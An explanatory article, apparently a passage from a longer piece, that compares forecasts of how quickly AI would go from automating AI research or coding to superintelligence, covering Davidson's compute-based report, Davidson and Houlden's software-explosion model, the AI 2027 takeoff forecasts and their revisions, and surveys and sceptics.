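The spread of past technologies is therefore a better guide to limited AI than to AI that can do every task of a manager or engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where the delay comes from people's decisions, because greater intelligence doesn't automatically give AI the authority to use it. A customer can refuse to trust an AI doctor, a court can require a human to take responsibility, and a company's owners can keep control of large decisions even when AI would decide better.

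The two views imply different outcomes for software, where physical delays are small and few laws require a human reviewer. If AI gets as good at reviewing and maintaining software as at writing it, and releases and use still barely rise, the main limits are what people want and will accept. If both rise sharply, other digital industries could change within a few years of the first affordable human-level AI, while medicine and manufacturing would still have to wait for trials and construction.

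## How long do forecasters expect the gap to last, and why do they disagree?

Most people who have modelled the gap in detail expect AI to go from automating AI research, or just its coding, to far surpassing humans within about one to three years, but they also see a substantial chance that it will take ten years or more. These forecasts cover only the length of the gap, so two people could agree on them while expecting human-level AI to arrive 15 years apart.

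The forecasts are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. Most end at superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, rather than at transformative impact.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do 100%. Davidson chose a starting point before human-level AI because he thought people disagreed more about progress up to human level than about progress after it.

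His numbers are out of date, but his method is still useful. He divided the distance between the two points by the speed of progress. He measured the distance in effective compute, and his best guess was that AI that can do every task takes 10,000 times as much to train as AI that can do a fifth of them. Covering that distance would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew 100-fold a year.

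The speed in his model depends on spending, chips and algorithms. AI also speeds up the work on chips and algorithms as it learns to do more of that work, which made the gap about 2.5 times shorter in his simulations. The other main input is the training compute that human-level AI would need with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations.

The 10,000-fold distance is the least certain part of the estimate. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs roughly ten times the training compute, so the distance could be as little as tenfold. But computers have often become superhuman at some tasks decades before they could do others, which suggests a much larger distance.

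The table shows Davidson's probabilities, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, and how they change with a different clock or a lower training requirement.

| What the clock measures | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Tasks in the economy, if human-level AI needs only 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

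The second row describes the same future as the first. Its gap is longer because it starts when AI reaches 20% of AI research, which Davidson expected to happen before AI reached 20% of the economy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the forecast as about three years until AI is able to do 100% of economic tasks, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. But Davidson thought that deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if the AI was under human control.

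### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start measuring much later, at full automation of AI research, which they define as a 900-fold increase in research labour. They don't set an end point. Instead, they estimate how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, better software alone could produce in one year.

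They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, and assume that compute stops growing. Software therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to bring three years of progress in one year. The result depends mainly on three inputs:

1. The initial jump is how many times faster software progress becomes when the AIs take over. Their range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
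2. The returns to research effort, r, determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
3. The distance to software's limits is how much it can still improve. Their range is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limit. With the median inputs, progress speeds up until software is a sixth of the way to that limit, then slows down.

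Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. Software improvements compressed at least three years of progress into one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18%. They round these figures to 60% and 20%, and warn against taking more than one digit seriously. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and o3.

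The 60% probability mostly reflects the size of the initial jump in the pace of progress. A sixfold jump is enough to fit three years of progress into one, and about 60% of the range used for the jump lies above six on a logarithmic scale. The probability would be about the same if the pace stayed constant after the jump. Further acceleration matters more for the extreme results, such as the 12% of simulations that fit ten years of progress into four months.

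With every input at its median, their equations give about 4.4 years of progress in the first 12 months. The table shows the approximate results when one input is moved to either end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input changed | Low value | Years of progress | High value | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump | 2 | 1.1 | 32 | 6.5 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | Almost 11 |
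| Distance to limits, in years of progress | 6 | 3.3 | 16 | 5.1 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The value of r makes the largest difference. At 0.4, an eightfold jump fades so quickly that the year brings no more progress than a normal one. At 3.6, software advances by about ten years of progress in the first three months and then reaches its limit. With an r of 1.2, a 32-fold jump adds less progress than one might expect, because progress slows well before software reaches the limit.

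Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants of the model. The first allowed for the time it takes to train new models, which barely changed the odds. The second started the simulation earlier, with AI that helps researchers only a little, and this raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%. But the second variant also assumes higher returns and more distant limits, since earlier AI systems wouldn't yet have found the easy improvements.

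### How long would people need?

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind AI 2027. They estimated how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no additional compute, and divided by how much they thought AI would speed up the research. The forecast starts at a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coder but is much faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers, and ends at superintelligence.

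| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Assumed speed-up during the step | Resulting time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

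They also gave a 15% chance that the first step would take no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. Their median for the whole process was about a year, but the 80% interval ran from three months to more than 70 years.

The three steps add up to 118 years of human work, which would take about 24 years if the speed-up never rose above 5, but only about five years if it rose to 25 and stopped there.

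Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate of 25 mainly on small surveys. Researchers' answers suggested that someone with a thirtieth of the compute would work at about 22% of their usual speed. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, so they would make progress about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 because there would be more researchers and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best, and reduced the result because copies of an AI would think alike. When they instead added up specific ways in which AI could help, they got 417, which they thought was too high.

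The larger speed-ups are more speculative. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls a speed-up in the thousands "colossal" and asks how a team of AIs could achieve it, though it accepts that a superintelligence would have better ideas than its critics. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the best human researchers are far better than the median ones at choosing experiments, and that there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of this skill. This makes large gains plausible but gives little support for the specific figure of 2,000.

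The estimates of how long each step would take human researchers are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years rests on the assumption that building AI as good as a leading company's median researcher would take about ten years' worth of research, and matching its best researcher would take five more. Those five years multiply the total research by 1.5. They define the next step as twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, that would double the total to 20 years. The next step would then quadruple it to 80, which adds 60 years. For the last step, their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

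Forecasters at the company FutureSearch also estimated how long the first two steps would take. They thought people would need only 11.5 years for the second, but still expected it to take a year with AI. That implies a speed-up of roughly 12 times, far below the 25 to 250 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their estimates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since replaced this method. Their new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), measures the gap from the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model allows compute to keep growing and focuses on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill they call research taste.

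The new model's median forecast is slower. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new one, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste were improving. The doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations. Very long gaps are also less likely in the new model, because progress comes from growth in compute as well as from software.

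Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% using his own judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs less compute.

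Forecasters have since revised the expected length of the gap much less than the expected arrival dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) slightly shortened Kokotajlo's forecast of the gap. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland put his median for the gap at two years and his 80th percentile at ten years or "a bit more".

Also in August, the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time needed to train new models, which made very short gaps less likely. Early results from a test of research taste also led Lifland to expect that skill to improve faster. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, adjusted his results by setting a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might not include. In most of his simulations, he also capped the gap at two, five or ten years to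 allow for automated work on hardware.

The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore exclude regulation and voluntary pauses, either of which could make the real gap much longer.

### Who expects a slower transition?

Broad surveys give much longer gaps. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply. Respondents thought 30 years might not be enough, even though this gap is measured from a later starting point than any of the others.

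Survey respondents may not have thought about the question for long. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that in a 2023 survey, answers about when AI would reach various milestones depended heavily on the wording. People who build detailed models have thought about the question for longer, but they are a small group who share many assumptions and often use one another's estimates. For example, Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial jump draws partly on AI 2027's figures.

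Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the sceptics who have considered the mechanism closely, doubt that a software-driven intelligence explosion would produce more than a tenfold gain from better algorithms, according to Davidson and Houlden. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that gain would equal only about a year of progress at the recent rate, however quickly it came.

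AI could still become very powerful without an explosion, but it would take longer. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) suggests that existing trends in compute and automation would probably be enough, even without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. The note also criticises the AI Futures model for having 33 parameters, compared with eight in its own model, and for being extremely sensitive to assumptions about time horizons.

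### Where the forecasts part ways

The main forecasts of the gap are as follows.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | 50% under 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | No end point | 60% for 3 years' progress in one |
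| Lifland in AXRP, August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years |

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that the tasks AI couldn't do would slow research far more than Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed. A later commenter, apparently the essay's author, agreed that this argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher does all the research, including choosing the experiments, so no human tasks remain to slow it down. This doesn't settle how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

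The length of the gap also depends on the end point. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the industrial expansion takes the next two years, as people build robots and the robots build more factories. The same scenario therefore gives a gap of less than a year to superintelligence and about three years to a transformed economy. Lifland told AXRP that it is hard to predict how long robots would take to double their numbers.

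Forecasters give different estimates of the initial jump because they disagree about AI research itself. Davidson and Houlden got a jump of 10 to 28 times from most of their methods, but they chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. A sceptic could choose 2, the bottom of their range, and forecast barely more than a normal year of progress in the first year.

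The forecasters also disagree about r. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people would need five years to get from the median researcher to the best, which implies an r of about 4. Even ten years would imply an r of about 2.3, while Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2. This difference in r probably explains much of why AI 2027 is faster. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

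Bottlenecks could rule out the faster forecasts. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute. Some critics prefer 0.7, which implies a fivefold ceiling and, with compute fixed, would limit progress in one year to 2.5 years' worth. The 60% chance of three years' progress in one year would then fall to zero, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

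The input with the least evidence is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human's lifetime of learning. Allowing for error, software could improve a hundredfold to a millionfold before it learns as efficiently as a person. They think it could then improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because people see little data, spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work, and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.

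An improvement that large has no precedent. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, which is less than three orders of magnitude, while Davidson and Houlden's range starts at six. If r is close to 1, the limit would matter little in the first year, as the narrow range in the table of inputs shows. If r is high, software could reach the limit within months, and the limit would then largely determine how capable AI was when the explosion ended.
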